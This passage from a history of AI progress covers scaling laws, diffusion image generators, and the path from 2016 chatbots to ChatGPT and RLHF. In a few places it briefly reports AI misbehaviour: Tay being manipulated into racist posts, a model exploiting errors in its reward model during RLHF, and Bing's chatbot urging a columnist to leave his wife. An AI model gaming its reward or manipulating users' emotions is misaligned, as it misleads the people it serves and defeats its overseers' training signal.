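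Developers followed the advice. By early 2022 the largest model of this type had 530 billion parameters, three times as many as GPT-3, but had trained on slightly less text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind then repeated the experiment with more than 400 models of up to 16 billion parameters in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They found that parameters and text should grow at the same rate. With ten times the compute, a developer should therefore use about 3.2 times as many parameters and 3.2 times as much text.

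They tested this with two models trained with about the same compute. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens of text, while the new model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. Chinchilla did better in 51 subjects and also took less compute to run, because it was a quarter of the size.

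The mistake of 2020 came partly from the training schedule. During training, the program adjusts the parameters in smaller and smaller steps, and the loss falls noticeably as the steps shrink. Kaplan and colleagues planned the same long schedule for all their models and took their results for shorter training from partway through, when the steps were still large. This made training on less text look worse than it was, and distorted the comparison between larger models and more text. Most of their models were also very small, many with fewer than 100 million parameters. Later researchers found further causes, including how the 2020 study counted parameters.

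Chinchilla had 20 tokens of text per parameter, whereas GPT-3 had fewer than two. At Chinchilla's ratio, GPT-3's compute would have been enough for a model with about 51 billion parameters and a trillion tokens. The ratio of 20 is approximate. One of DeepMind's three methods put the exponent for model size between 0.454 and 0.455, an implausibly narrow range for a few hundred training runs. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate that method from partly reconstructed data, disputes those margins of error. The main finding, that text and parameters should grow about equally, does not depend on them, because the other two methods supported it and Chinchilla itself performed well.

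The correction gave reason to expect further progress. Laboratories had been using their compute inefficiently and could get better models from the same chips if they could find enough text. Estimates of the compute saved range from twofold to fourfold, about the same benefit as a year of normal growth in compute.

### Compute, methods and data

Epoch AI's estimate that scale accounts for about two-thirds of a decade's progress in language models comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024). They collected the results of 231 models on standard texts and fitted a version of the scaling law in which methods improve every year. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months. If that pace held from 2014 to 2023, better methods reduced the compute needed by a factor of up to 22,000, while the compute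 actually used grew about a millionfold.

The two factors multiply, so their shares have to be compared on a logarithmic scale. A million is 10^6 and 22,000 is about 10^4.3, so compute contributes 6 parts out of 10.3, or 58%. Ho and colleagues round this up to "slightly under two-thirds". They also calculated each factor's share of the improvement between particular models. Scaling up, with more parameters and more text, accounts for 93% of the improvement between the earliest suitable Transformer language model in their data, from 2018, and GPT-3.

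The estimate for methods is uncertain, however. Compute and methods improved at the same time, which makes their effects hard to separate, and no one observed a 22,000-fold saving in the data. In the conference version of the paper, Ho and colleagues gave a range of 2 to 22 months for the halving time. The calculation also assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small model as in a large one.

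Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training small networks with and without the improvements of the past decade and measuring how much compute each one saved. Most of the improvements saved less than half the compute, and the same proportion at every network size they tried. Together, all the changes they tested, including the switch from recurrent networks to Transformers, made a very small model only about eight times as efficient.

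Unlike most other improvements in methods, the Transformer brought a benefit that grew with scale. To reach a fairly high loss, which takes little compute, a recurrent network needed 8 times as much compute as a Transformer. To reach a lower loss, it needed 29 times as much. If that trend continues to the compute of a typical notable model of 2023, switching to Transformers cut the compute needed by a factor of about 350, even when model size followed the flawed advice of 2020. Correcting that advice cut it by a further factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, the two changes make up 88% of the progress in methods that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct.

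The researchers' largest Transformer had 29 million parameters, one six-thousandth as many as GPT-3, so the factor of 350 depends on a very long extrapolation. The two changes still accounted for most of the gains when they varied the key exponent by 25% in either direction. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) also found that the largest gains came from methods that depend on compute.

If this is right, there is no single answer to how much credit belongs to compute and how much to ideas. Ho and colleagues estimate that the Transformer was worth about a 7-fold increase in compute, while Gundlach and colleagues estimate 8-fold to several hundred-fold, depending on the size of the model. In 2017 an academic with a few graphics chips would have seen a useful improvement, but only laboratories that could afford much larger models saw the Transformer's full value. This is another reason why outsiders,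 including many researchers, could underestimate it.

Ho and colleagues could not distinguish better text from better use of the same text, and Gundlach and colleagues did no experiments on data quality. The blog post *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues that better data accounts for most of what is called algorithmic progress. In September 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and a co-author published an experiment, *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They compared the gain from replacing GPT-2's design with that of a modern open model to the gain from replacing a copy of GPT-2's web pages with a large, carefully filtered collection of text. Better text helped more, though they warn against concluding that the work on models was unimportant. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* now also says that most of the gains may have come from data quality,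 and that changing some assumptions could shift its estimates almost tenfold.

The experiment by Patel and his co-author begins in 2019, after the Transformer had replaced recurrent networks, so it doesn't contradict the finding that this replacement was the most valuable change. Among the best of the newest models, scale still seems to matter most. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes an 18-fold increase in the odds of a correct answer to scale, and a twofold increase to methods shared across the industry, between the first and last leading models it compares. Among small models, methods matter more than scale, because companies have used better methods to get the same scores from far fewer parameters.

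### Who expected scaling to work

OpenAI bet on scale before it had a formula for its effects. Microsoft invested $1 billion in the company in July 2019, half a year before Kaplan and colleagues published the scaling law. Even then, the laboratories had only a regular pattern and a willingness to spend a few million dollars on the assumption that it would continue. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that they had no solid theoretical understanding of any of their laws and that the curves would have to flatten eventually. Jeremy Andrews, the head of a web development firm, is therefore wrong to argue in *What the AI Insiders Knew (and When They Knew It)* (2026) that the leading laboratories had "mathematical proof that scaling worked" years before ChatGPT.

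The best-known case for scaling from outside the laboratories is *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay that the independent writer Gwern Branwen began in May 2020 in response to GPT-3. In its strong form, the hypothesis is that once researchers have a design that scales well, they can simply train larger and larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it helps with prediction. Gwern was struck by how little the field had reacted to GPT-3. Google Brain and DeepMind had more money and chips than OpenAI, and Google had invented the Transformer, but Gwern thought they didn't believe in scaling as OpenAI's leaders did. According to Gwern, DeepMind expected progress to come from finding the right set of algorithms and saw scale as only one ingredient.

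That was a fair description of 2020, but it soon went out of date. DeepMind presented Gopher, a larger model than GPT-3, at the end of 2021. Gwern was right about how much more progress scale would bring, but the essay slightly overstates its importance. Later models also needed a better balance between the number of parameters and the amount of training text. They needed instruction tuning, too, before most people could use them.

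Many language researchers thought scaling was nearly exhausted. In the spring of 2020, Yonatan Bisk and colleagues pointed out that a recent model with twice as many parameters as its predecessor had gained only 1.5 percentage points on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage. They concluded that expanding hardware and data by orders of magnitude "is not the path forward". Within weeks, GPT-3 raised the best score from 68% to 76% without any examples and to 86% with a few. Bisk and colleagues had also argued, more broadly, that a program can't fully learn what words mean from text alone, without perceiving and acting in the world. GPT-3's higher score doesn't settle that question, but it does show that inferring a plateau from a single doubling was risky.

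After GPT-3, more experts accepted that language models would keep improving with scale. At a workshop described in *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), several participants expected much larger models to keep improving, and others found it remarkable that scale alone had produced GPT-3's abilities. But people who expected improvement still underestimated it. In 2021, a group of 73 experienced forecasters predicted the best score on MMLU, a benchmark on which GPT-3 had reached 43.9%. On average, they expected 57.1% by June 2022 and 63.4% by June 2023. Chinchilla scored 67.6% in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out.

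## Image generators

Between 2018 and 2022, language models improved mostly because companies made them larger, while image generators improved mainly because researchers switched to a different method. In 2018 the best program for faces could produce a convincing photograph of a person who did not exist, but it didn't let users describe the person they wanted. By the end of 2022 millions of people had tried programs that could draw almost anything from a written request, such as a teddy bear on a skateboard in Times Square.

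### A contest between two networks

The faces came from a **generative adversarial network** (GAN), a design that dates from *Generative Adversarial Nets* by Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014). They compared it to counterfeiters competing with the police. One network, the generator G, turns a list of random numbers z into an image. A second network, the discriminator D, receives an image x and estimates the probability that it is a real one from the training data. Both train on the same quantity:

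V = average of log D(x) over real images + average of log(1 − D(G(z))) over generated images

Training adjusts D to raise V and adjusts G to lower it. If D outputs a 90% probability of being real for real images and 10% for generated ones, V is about −0.2. If the generated images are indistinguishable from real ones, D can do no better than output 50% every time, and V falls to about −1.4.

In a GAN, each network's task changes whenever the other improves, whereas in supervised learning the right answers stay the same. Training can fail if either network outpaces the other. If the discriminator becomes much better than the generator, it rejects all the generator's images, and the generator gets little information about which changes would help. If the generator trains too long against an unchanged discriminator, it may produce only a few images that pass, whatever random numbers it is given.

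DeepMind ran into these problems with BigGAN, which generated pictures in the 1,000 categories of ImageNet. *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* (Brock, Donahue and Simonyan, 2018) called GAN training "notoriously brittle". The models improved for a while and then collapsed, so DeepMind used copies saved shortly before. Restricting the discriminator prevented the collapse but lowered one measure of image quality by 45%. The discriminator had also memorised its training photographs. It classified more than 98% of them correctly but did hardly better than chance on new ones.

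BigGAN was good at dogs, which are common in ImageNet and which people recognise largely by their texture. It did badly on crowds and on faces in varying positions. Nvidia's StyleGAN had an easier task. Karras, Laine and Aila trained it on 70,000 portraits, aligned and cropped so that the eyes were always in about the same place (*A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*, 2018). Its faces were sharp at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, down to individual hairs. In February 2019 the website This Person Does Not Exist began showing a new StyleGAN face each time someone loaded the page. Many people visited, but they could only look at the faces.

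### Learning to remove noise

A **diffusion model** learns to turn noise into an image. The idea dates from 2015, but the images were poor until Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, found a simpler way to train the network:

1. Take an image x₀ from the training data and pick a random step t between 1 and 1,000.
2. Mix the image with random noise ε, using more noise for a larger t. At step 500 the mixture is 0.28 times the image plus 0.96 times the noise. By step 1,000 less than 1% of the image remains.
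3. Give the network the mixture and the number t, and have it predict the noise.
4. Adjust the parameters to make the prediction more accurate.

The training loss is the average squared difference between the noise that went into the mixture and the noise that the network predicted:

L = average of ‖ε − ε_θ(√ᾱₜ x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) ε, t)‖²

ε_θ is the prediction of the network with parameters θ, and the brackets contain the network's inputs, the mixture from step 2 and t. As t rises, ᾱₜ falls from almost 1 to almost 0, so the mixture contains less of the image and more noise.

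To generate an image, the program starts with pure noise. At each of 1,000 steps, the network predicts the noise, and the program removes a small part of it and adds a little fresh noise. The first predictions are vague, since almost any picture could be hidden under that much noise. Small steps let a rough composition form first and the details later.

The program added the noise itself, so it always has the right answer. Like predicting the next word of a text, this requires no human labels, and there is no second network to keep in balance. But the model was slower than a GAN, because it ran its network 1,000 times per image instead of once.

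### How diffusion overtook GANs

Researchers usually compare image generators by their **Fréchet inception distance** (FID). An image classifier converts every picture into a list of numbers that describe its content, and FID measures how far the generated pictures differ from real ones in the average and spread of these numbers. If the list contained only one number, with mean m and standard deviation s, the formula would be

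FID = (m_real − m_generated)² + (s_real − s_generated)²

The full version does the same for the whole list and also accounts for how the numbers vary together. A lower score is better. A generator that draws the same perfect dog every time gets a bad score because its spread is too small. Scores are comparable only on the same set of images, and they don't always agree with human judgement.

Ho, Jain and Abbeel's model scored 3.17 on 32-by-32-pixel images, slightly better than the best comparable GAN's 3.26, but GANs stayed ahead on larger and more varied pictures. The best version of BigGAN, from early 2019, still held the ImageNet record in spring 2021, so anyone who tracked only that score would have seen a plateau of about two years.

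The plateau ended in May 2021, when Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, published these scores:

| Image size in pixels | BigGAN, best version | Diffusion with guidance | Diffusion with guidance and enlargement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 × 128 | 6.02 | 2.97 | not reported |
| 256 × 256 | 6.95 | 4.59 | 3.94 |
| 512 × 512 | 8.43 | 7.72 | 3.85 |

**Guidance** means steering each step towards a chosen subject, such as a corgi. Dhariwal and Nichol did this with a classifier trained on noisy images. Without guidance, their model scored 10.94 at 256 pixels, worse than BigGAN's score.

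This made the result open to doubt, because FID also relies on a classifier. Guidance might have produced images that fool classifiers without looking any better. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (Ho and Salimans, 2022) tested this with a form of guidance that uses no classifier. The improvement was similar, so fooling classifiers can't be the main explanation.

Most of the improvement was in variety. At 256 pixels, the diffusion model scored 0.52 on a measure of how much of the variety in real pictures a model covers, up from 0.28 for BigGAN. Its score for the realism of individual pictures was slightly lower, at 0.82 compared with BigGAN's 0.87. The diffusion model's samples included single flamingos and a fish with nobody holding it, which were missing from BigGAN's.

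GANs could still be improved. At the end of 2021 they held the best score on the portraits used for StyleGAN, although a diffusion model had overtaken them on another set of faces. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Image Synthesis with GANs* (2023) found that a later GAN matched a diffusion model with four times as many parameters. BigGAN had also stayed stable when DeepMind trained it on 292 million images, so more data might have partly solved the problem of unstable training. But diffusion models were easier to train on the varied pictures that a program must learn from to draw whatever people ask for.

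### From captions to pictures

An image generator needs a link between pictures and ordinary language to follow a request like "a corgi in a bow tie and a birthday hat", because ImageNet has a category for corgis but not for such specific descriptions. In January 2021, OpenAI released CLIP, a model that provides this link. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million images with text from the internet.

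CLIP has two networks, one that converts an image into a list of numbers and one that does the same for a caption. In each round of training, CLIP processes 32,768 images and their captions, which makes about a billion possible pairs. Training makes the two lists more similar for the 32,768 correct pairs and less similar for all the others. Radford and colleagues had first tried to predict the exact words of each caption, but learning to match whole captions was about twelve times as efficient. After training, CLIP recognised ImageNet photographs as accurately as a well-known network from 2015, without having trained on any of ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled examples.

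CLIP can't draw, but it can score how well a picture fits a caption. Because OpenAI had published the model, hobbyists could use these scores to steer GANs and diffusion models towards a written description. OpenAI itself then found that the classifier-free method worked better. The network predicts the noise twice at every step, once with the caption c and once with an empty caption ∅, and the program exaggerates the difference:

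guided prediction = ε(∅) + s × (ε(c) − ε(∅))

Suppose the network predicts 0.2 for one pixel without the caption and 0.3 with it. If the guidance strength s is 3, the program uses 0.2 + 3 × 0.1 = 0.5. A higher s makes pictures fit the caption more closely but also makes them more alike.

*GLIDE* (Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues, December 2021) used this method in a text-to-image model with 3.5 billion parameters. Human judges preferred its pictures to the first DALL-E's 87% of the time for realism and 69% of the time for matching the caption. The two models had trained on the same data with about the same compute, so this improvement, unlike the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3, came from a better method.

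DALL-E 2 followed in April 2022. *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2022) describes its two stages. One model converts the caption into the list of numbers that CLIP would produce for a suitable picture. A diffusion model then draws a picture from those numbers at 64 by 64 pixels, and two more diffusion models enlarge it to 1,024 by 1,024. Ramesh and colleagues found the pictures comparable in quality to GLIDE's and more varied. Google presented Imagen a month later. *Image Generation Models* (2026), a technical history of the field, describes Imagen as simpler in design but reliant on a very large language model to process the caption.

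### Making it cheap enough for home computers

Diffusion models still required a lot of computation. Training the most powerful ones took the equivalent of 150 to 1,000 days on a single high-end graphics chip, and generating 50,000 small images took about five days on a newer one. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) pointed out that most of the data in a digital image describes details that people hardly notice, and that much of the network's computation went into those details.

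Their solution, **latent diffusion**, first trains a separate network to compress images and restore them. The diffusion model then adds and removes noise only in the compressed version, and the program restores the full picture once, at the end. Stable Diffusion uses this method to shrink a picture of 512 by 512 pixels from about 786,000 numbers to about 16,000. The model takes in the text through attention, the Transformer's central calculation, which lets each part of the picture draw on the relevant words.

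Rombach and colleagues measured the speedup from compression by having models fill in missing parts of images. Compressing each side of the image fourfold made the model about three times as fast to train and almost four times as fast to run at 256 pixels, and the pictures scored better. Too much compression lost details that the diffusion model could not recover. Their text-to-image model almost matched GLIDE's FID, 12.6 against 12.2, with less than a third of the parameters.

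They also needed captioned images, and OpenAI had not published its own collection. *LAION-400M* (Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues, 2021) describes how a volunteer group called LAION used CLIP to select 400 million pairs of images and texts and made them public. OpenAI therefore helped outsiders build a competitor to DALL-E 2 by publishing CLIP.

### The three releases of 2022

OpenAI opened DALL-E 2 slowly because it was worried about misuse. At first, about 200 artists, researchers and other trusted people could use it, and from May 2022 OpenAI added 1,000 a week. In July it began inviting a million people from its waiting list and charging for heavier use (OpenAI, *DALL·E now available in beta*, 2022). It dropped the waiting list on 28 September.

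Midjourney, a small independent company, opened its generator to everyone on 12 July. Users typed requests into the chat service Discord, where they could see other people's pictures and copy the requests that produced them. In late August a picture made with Midjourney won first prize for digital art at the Colorado State Fair, and newspapers around the world reported artists' angry reaction.

Stable Diffusion came from the start-up Stability AI, whose *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* credits Rombach and Patrick Esser, his co-author on the latent diffusion paper, with leading the work. Just over a thousand researchers received it in early August, according to ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022), and from 22 August anyone could download it. In *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal* (2022), the programmer Simon Willison wrote that the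 crucial difference from DALL-E was that "they released the whole thing". According to The Decoder's *Open Source DALL-E "Stable Diffusion" is now available via website*, it should need only 5.1 gigabytes of graphics memory, which many gaming computers had, and should also run on recent MacBooks, at several minutes per picture.

| | DALL-E 2 | Midjourney | Stable Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open to everyone | 28 September 2022 | 12 July 2022 | 22 August 2022 |
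| Where it ran | OpenAI's computers | Midjourney's computers, through Discord | The user's own computer, or a website |
| Price | 50 free requests in the first month and 15 in each later month; $15 for 115 more | About 25 free pictures, then from $10 a month | Free on one's own computer |
| Use in 2022 | 1.5 million users in September, 3 million in November | Over a million Discord members by August | Over 200,000 developers by October, by the company's count |

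These figures measure different things, so they don't show which program was most popular. Nobody could count or control the pictures that people made with Stable Diffusion at home. ETCentric noted that the program lacked the filters that stopped DALL-E 2 from depicting public figures.

### Quality or access?

Image generators were good before they were widely available. GLIDE was about as good as DALL-E 2 in December 2021, but OpenAI released only a smaller version trained on filtered data, because it feared that the full model would make convincing disinformation and deepfakes easier to produce. Few people outside the field heard of GLIDE. Google did not release Imagen in 2022, and it never became widely known either.

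Use of DALL-E 2 also grew as OpenAI gave more people access. OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) reported more than 1.5 million users and 2 million images a day. Five weeks later, OpenAI's *DALL·E API now available in public beta* (2022) reported more than 3 million users and 4 million images a day. OpenAI had not released a better model in between, but both figures roughly doubled, so the average user was making about as many images as before.

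Access could even make up for poor quality for a while. In June 2022 DALL-E mini, a free imitation by independent developers, became an internet joke even though its faces were smeared and barely recognisable. But access was not enough on its own. This Person Does Not Exist was free, open to everyone and highly realistic in 2019, but it remained a curiosity because visitors couldn't choose what it generated. DALL-E 2's pictures spread on social media in April 2022 even though only a few hundred people could use the program at the time.

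Text control and better image quality made image generators worth using, but they seemed to arrive suddenly mostly because the public got access to all three programs within eleven weeks. Researchers had taken almost two years to get from the first good diffusion models to DALL-E 2, and anyone who read their papers could follow the progress.

### Images and video in 2026

Image generation has since become a standard feature of general assistants such as ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. When OpenAI built a new image generator into ChatGPT in March 2025, 130 million people made more than 700 million pictures in about a week, by the company's count. Per day, that is roughly 25 times as many as DALL-E produced in November 2022. The new generator was much better, but it was also in an app people already used. OpenAI says it produces an image piece by piece, much as a language model produces text.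 The first DALL-E also worked this way.

Video generators apply diffusion to compressed clips instead of single images. This is harder because a ten-second clip contains about 240 frames, and people and objects have to stay consistent between frames. OpenAI showed clips of up to a minute from its Sora model in February 2024, and Google's Veo 3 added matching speech and sound effects in May 2025. In 2022 viewers could often recognise generated pictures by mangled hands and misspelt signs. As of 2026 the leading generators usually get both right, so the absence of these mistakes is no evidence that a picture is real.

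## Chat assistants from 2016 to ChatGPT

Companies had offered the public free chatbots for years before ChatGPT, so access can't be the main reason it succeeded. In the spring of 2016, within weeks of AlphaGo's match, Microsoft and Facebook both promoted chatbots as a successor to apps, but most people who tried them stopped using them. ChatGPT applied a different technology to the same product idea.

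### The chatbots of 2016

Microsoft released Tay, an experimental chatbot for casual conversation, on Twitter on 23 March 2016, eight days after AlphaGo's last game in Seoul. Tay imitated a young American and picked up phrases from the people who wrote to it. Users soon found that it would repeat whatever they told it to, and they got it to post racist messages. Microsoft took it offline within a day and apologised. Even so, a week after the launch, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told developers that bots were the new apps.

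In April 2016 Facebook let outside companies build bots for its Messenger service. Mark Zuckerberg's example was ordering flowers without phoning the florist. Developers made about 100,000 bots in the first year, but most could do only one or two things, and a website was usually quicker.

Facebook's own assistant, M, was more ambitious. From August 2015, a few thousand people in California could ask it for almost anything, including restaurant bookings and gifts. Human workers did whatever the software couldn't, and Facebook hoped to automate more by training the software on what they did. By one insider's estimate, the software never handled more than 30% of requests. Facebook closed M in January 2018, and Wired's *Facebook's Head of AI Says the Field Will Soon ‘Hit the Wall’* (2019) listed it among the company's "notable AI flops".

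Voice assistants found a large audience. Apple launched Siri in 2011, Amazon launched Alexa in 2014, and Google launched its Assistant in 2016. People used them mainly to play music, set timers and check the weather, which earned the companies little. In November 2022, the month of ChatGPT's release, American media reported that Amazon's devices business, including Alexa, was on course to lose about $10 billion that year.

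### Intents and slots

Apart from Tay, these assistants worked much like a form that the user fills in by talking. Suppose someone writes "Book a table for two in Leeds on Friday":

1. A classifier, trained on labelled example sentences, assigns the message to one of a fixed list of **intents**, such as "book a table" or "cancel a booking".
2. The program looks for the details that this intent requires, called **slots**. It finds the city, the day and the number of people, but no time.
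3. A hand-written flow chart determines the next step. The time slot is empty, so the bot asks "What time would you like?"
4. When every slot is full, the bot sends the details to a booking system and puts the result into a prepared sentence.

If no intent fits well enough, the bot apologises and asks the user to rephrase.

Because people write all of the bot's replies in advance, it won't insult anyone or invent a booking. A bank that wants customers to report lost cards may need nothing more. But a request like "the same as last week, unless Anna is still ill" is clear and still fits none of the intents. A designer can add a rule for it, but other unexpected requests will follow, just as driverless cars keep meeting rare situations.

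Errors also accumulate over a conversation. If the program interprets 90% of messages correctly, a booking that takes five messages goes through without a mistake only 59% of the time (0.9^5). More training data reduces such errors, but it doesn't add new intents. The assistants therefore got better at recognising requests that someone had planned for, but the range of requests they could handle grew only as fast as people could write new flow charts.

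### Meena and LaMDA

Google's researchers replaced the flow chart with a single neural network. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) describes Meena, a model trained to predict the next message in public social media conversations. It had 2.6 billion parameters and learned from 40 billion words.

People chatted with Meena and other chatbots about anything they liked, and paid online workers judged whether each reply made sense and, if so, whether it was specific to the conversation. Specificity was needed because, in a related test, a trivial program that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok" made sense 70% of the time. The chatbots were then compared by a score that averaged the percentage of replies that made sense and the percentage that were specific.

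| | How it produces replies | Score |
|---|---|---|
| People | | 86% |
| Meena | One network with 2.6 billion parameters, plus a filter | 79% |
| Mitsuku, five-time winner of a chatbot contest | Mostly hand-written rules | 56% |
| DialoGPT (Microsoft) | One network with 0.8 billion parameters | 48% |
| XiaoIce (Microsoft, in Chinese) | Several components | 31% |

The comparison was unfair to XiaoIce, because the researchers could test only a reduced version and its designers had prioritized companionship over precise answers. The most important result was that versions of Meena that predicted text better also got better ratings, with prediction accuracy accounting for 93% of the variation in the scores. In the same month, OpenAI published its scaling law, which showed that a laboratory could improve prediction accuracy by using more compute.

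Google had plenty of compute. It trained Meena on 164 passes through the training text, about 10 trillion tokens in total. At six operations per parameter per token, the training took roughly 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP, half of what OpenAI used for GPT-3.

Its successor, LaMDA, had 137 billion parameters and was trained on 1.56 trillion words. Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) found that larger models gave more sensible and interesting replies but were hardly any safer. So they had workers label the replies in thousands of conversations, and trained LaMDA to predict those labels. For each message, LaMDA then wrote several candidate replies, discarded any it rated unsafe and sent the one it rated highest.

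LaMDA could also check its drafts with a search engine. In one conversation about the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne, its draft reply included the claim that she had inspired the painter Joan Miró. But Miró was active until the late 1960s, and Gascoigne's first solo exhibitions were in the 1970s. After two searches, LaMDA replaced the claim with a true one, that Gascoigne had practised Japanese flower arrangement before turning to sculpture.

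With these additions, 92.3% of replies made sense, but known sources supported only 73.2% of the replies that contained factual claims. Workers with the same search tools did far better and also gave safer replies.

Google never released Meena. Most of the public first heard of LaMDA in June 2022, when the Google engineer Blake Lemoine said it was sentient. Google rejected the claim and dismissed Lemoine. From August 2022, Google let a limited number of people try LaMDA in a few narrow demonstrations.

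Google's co-founder Sergey Brin has since called this caution a mistake. At Stanford in December 2025, he said that Google had not taken the Transformer seriously enough and had underinvested in compute for it (Brin, 2025, *Google Origins and AI Futures*). "We were too scared to bring it to people because chatbots say dumb things," he added, crediting OpenAI with a "super smart insight" in going ahead. He was speaking three years after ChatGPT, when Google's decision was easy to criticise. LaMDA's test results make the fear understandable, since people go to Google for facts and more than a quarter of the model's factual replies had no supporting source. Outsiders have often suggested another motive, that a chatbot might have replaced searches that earned Google advertising money.

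### Instruction tuning

OpenAI's work toward an assistant began with complaints that GPT-3 continued the text of users' requests instead of following them. In one test, when asked in French to write a short story about a frog who travels back in time to ancient Greece, GPT-3 replied with three more story ideas, as if continuing a list of writing exercises.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, changed this behaviour by training GPT-3 further. They called the result InstructGPT, and it answered the same request with a story about a frog. They hired about 40 contractors and proceeded in three steps:

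1. **Demonstrations.** The contractors wrote good answers to requests. GPT-3 trained on about 13,000 requests with supervised learning, so that it learned to imitate the answers.
2. **Ratings.** For each of 33,000 other requests, the model wrote several answers, and a contractor ranked between four and nine of them. The researchers used these rankings to train a second network, the **reward model**, to give each answer a score.
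3. **Reinforcement learning.** The model from step 1 answered 31,000 further requests, the reward model scored the answers, and training made high-scoring answers more likely. The algorithm was the one OpenAI had used for its Dota 2 system.

The ranking step makes good use of people's time, because comparing answers is easier than writing them, and ranking nine answers yields 36 comparisons. If the reward model gives answers A and B the scores r_A and r_B, it predicts that a person will prefer A with probability

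P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The difference between the reward model's scores for two responses determines the predicted probability that a contractor will prefer the first. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Elo ratings predict the winner of a chess game in the same way. Training adjusts the reward model to raise the probability of the choices the contractors made.

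Step 3 has the weakness that Irpan described in robots, since a model can learn to exploit errors in its reward. The researchers therefore subtracted a penalty:

reward = r − β × log(p_new / p_old)

Here p_new is the probability the model now assigns to its answer, p_old is the probability the model from step 1 would have assigned to it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. A strange answer may score well with the reward model, but its p_old is very low, so only an extremely high score would outweigh the penalty.

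The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. They preferred the full-sized InstructGPT model to GPT-3 85% of the time. On tasks such as summarising a given text, the InstructGPT models added information that was not in the text in 21% of their answers, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

Raters preferred the small model because a plain summary is more useful to someone who asks for one than a fluent continuation of the request. The small model did not know more than the large one. Tuning lowered scores on some standard benchmarks until the researchers mixed ordinary pretraining text back in. Ouyang and colleagues noted that classification and question answering, which such benchmarks mostly test, made up only about 18% of what OpenAI's customers wanted. Most requests were for writing or ideas, so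 benchmark scores were a poor guide to whether people would like a model.

The contractors who judged the final models had also supplied the training data, which might have biased their judgments, but a separate group who had supplied none reached similar conclusions. The contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so no model could have satisfied them all.

Tuning was cheap. For the full-sized model it took less than 2% of the compute that had gone into training GPT-3.

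### The release of ChatGPT

John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who led the work on ChatGPT, told Patel in 2024 that it grew out of a system his team had built to answer questions using web pages. The team found that people always wanted to ask a follow-up question, and began a conversational version on a newer model, GPT-3.5. OpenAI had finished pretraining GPT-3.5 in early 2022, and it turned out to be good at helping programmers.

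The tuning followed InstructGPT's three steps with different data. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT*, trainers wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant. OpenAI mixed these with the InstructGPT data, converted into dialogues. Schulman found that this gave better results partly because the trainers understood the task. Most people have an idea of how a helpful robot should talk, but "Complete this text in a helpful way" is a confusing instruction.

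OpenAI's team was unsure whether to release ChatGPT. GPT-4 had finished training in August and was clearly better, though still unreliable. techyes' *Chatgpt openai history two year anniversary* (2024) describes debates over whether to wait for GPT-4 and whether to offer a narrower tool for meetings, writing or code. The team thought no earlier chatbot had succeeded. Two weeks before ChatGPT's release, Facebook's parent company, Meta, had released Galactica, a language model for scientists, and withdrawn it within days because it made up research. But OpenAI had heard rumours that its competitor Anthropic was working on a chatbot, and according to Briefly's *OpenAI launched ChatGPT and doubled in size. The result was pure chaos*, these hastened the decision.

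OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview" (OpenAI, 2022). The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it an "early demo of what's possible" (quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test*). Willison (2023) cites a report in *The Atlantic* that some OpenAI employees bet on how many people would try it in the first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but a million people had signed up within five days.

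Later figures are less certain. Capital Brief's *OpenAI turned an accident into a $86 billion startup* repeats the claim that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, which analysts based on estimates of web traffic. At about the same time, the *New York Times* reported more than 30 million users, citing two people who knew the company's figures. Willison, in *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*, considered this number much more reliable. Even this lower figure was 300 times the highest bet, though the bet was for one week. OpenAI first reported 100 million weekly users in November 2023. By September 2026, it counted 1.2 billion weekly users across all its products.

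Competitors reacted within weeks. The AI blogger Louis Bouchard recounts that Google's chief executive declared an internal "Code Red". In February 2023, Google announced Bard, a chatbot based on LaMDA, and Microsoft added a chatbot based on an OpenAI model to its search engine, Bing. Both soon caused the kind of embarrassment Google had feared. An advertisement for Bard contained a false claim about a space telescope, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Bing's chatbot told a newspaper columnist that it loved him and that he should leave his wife.

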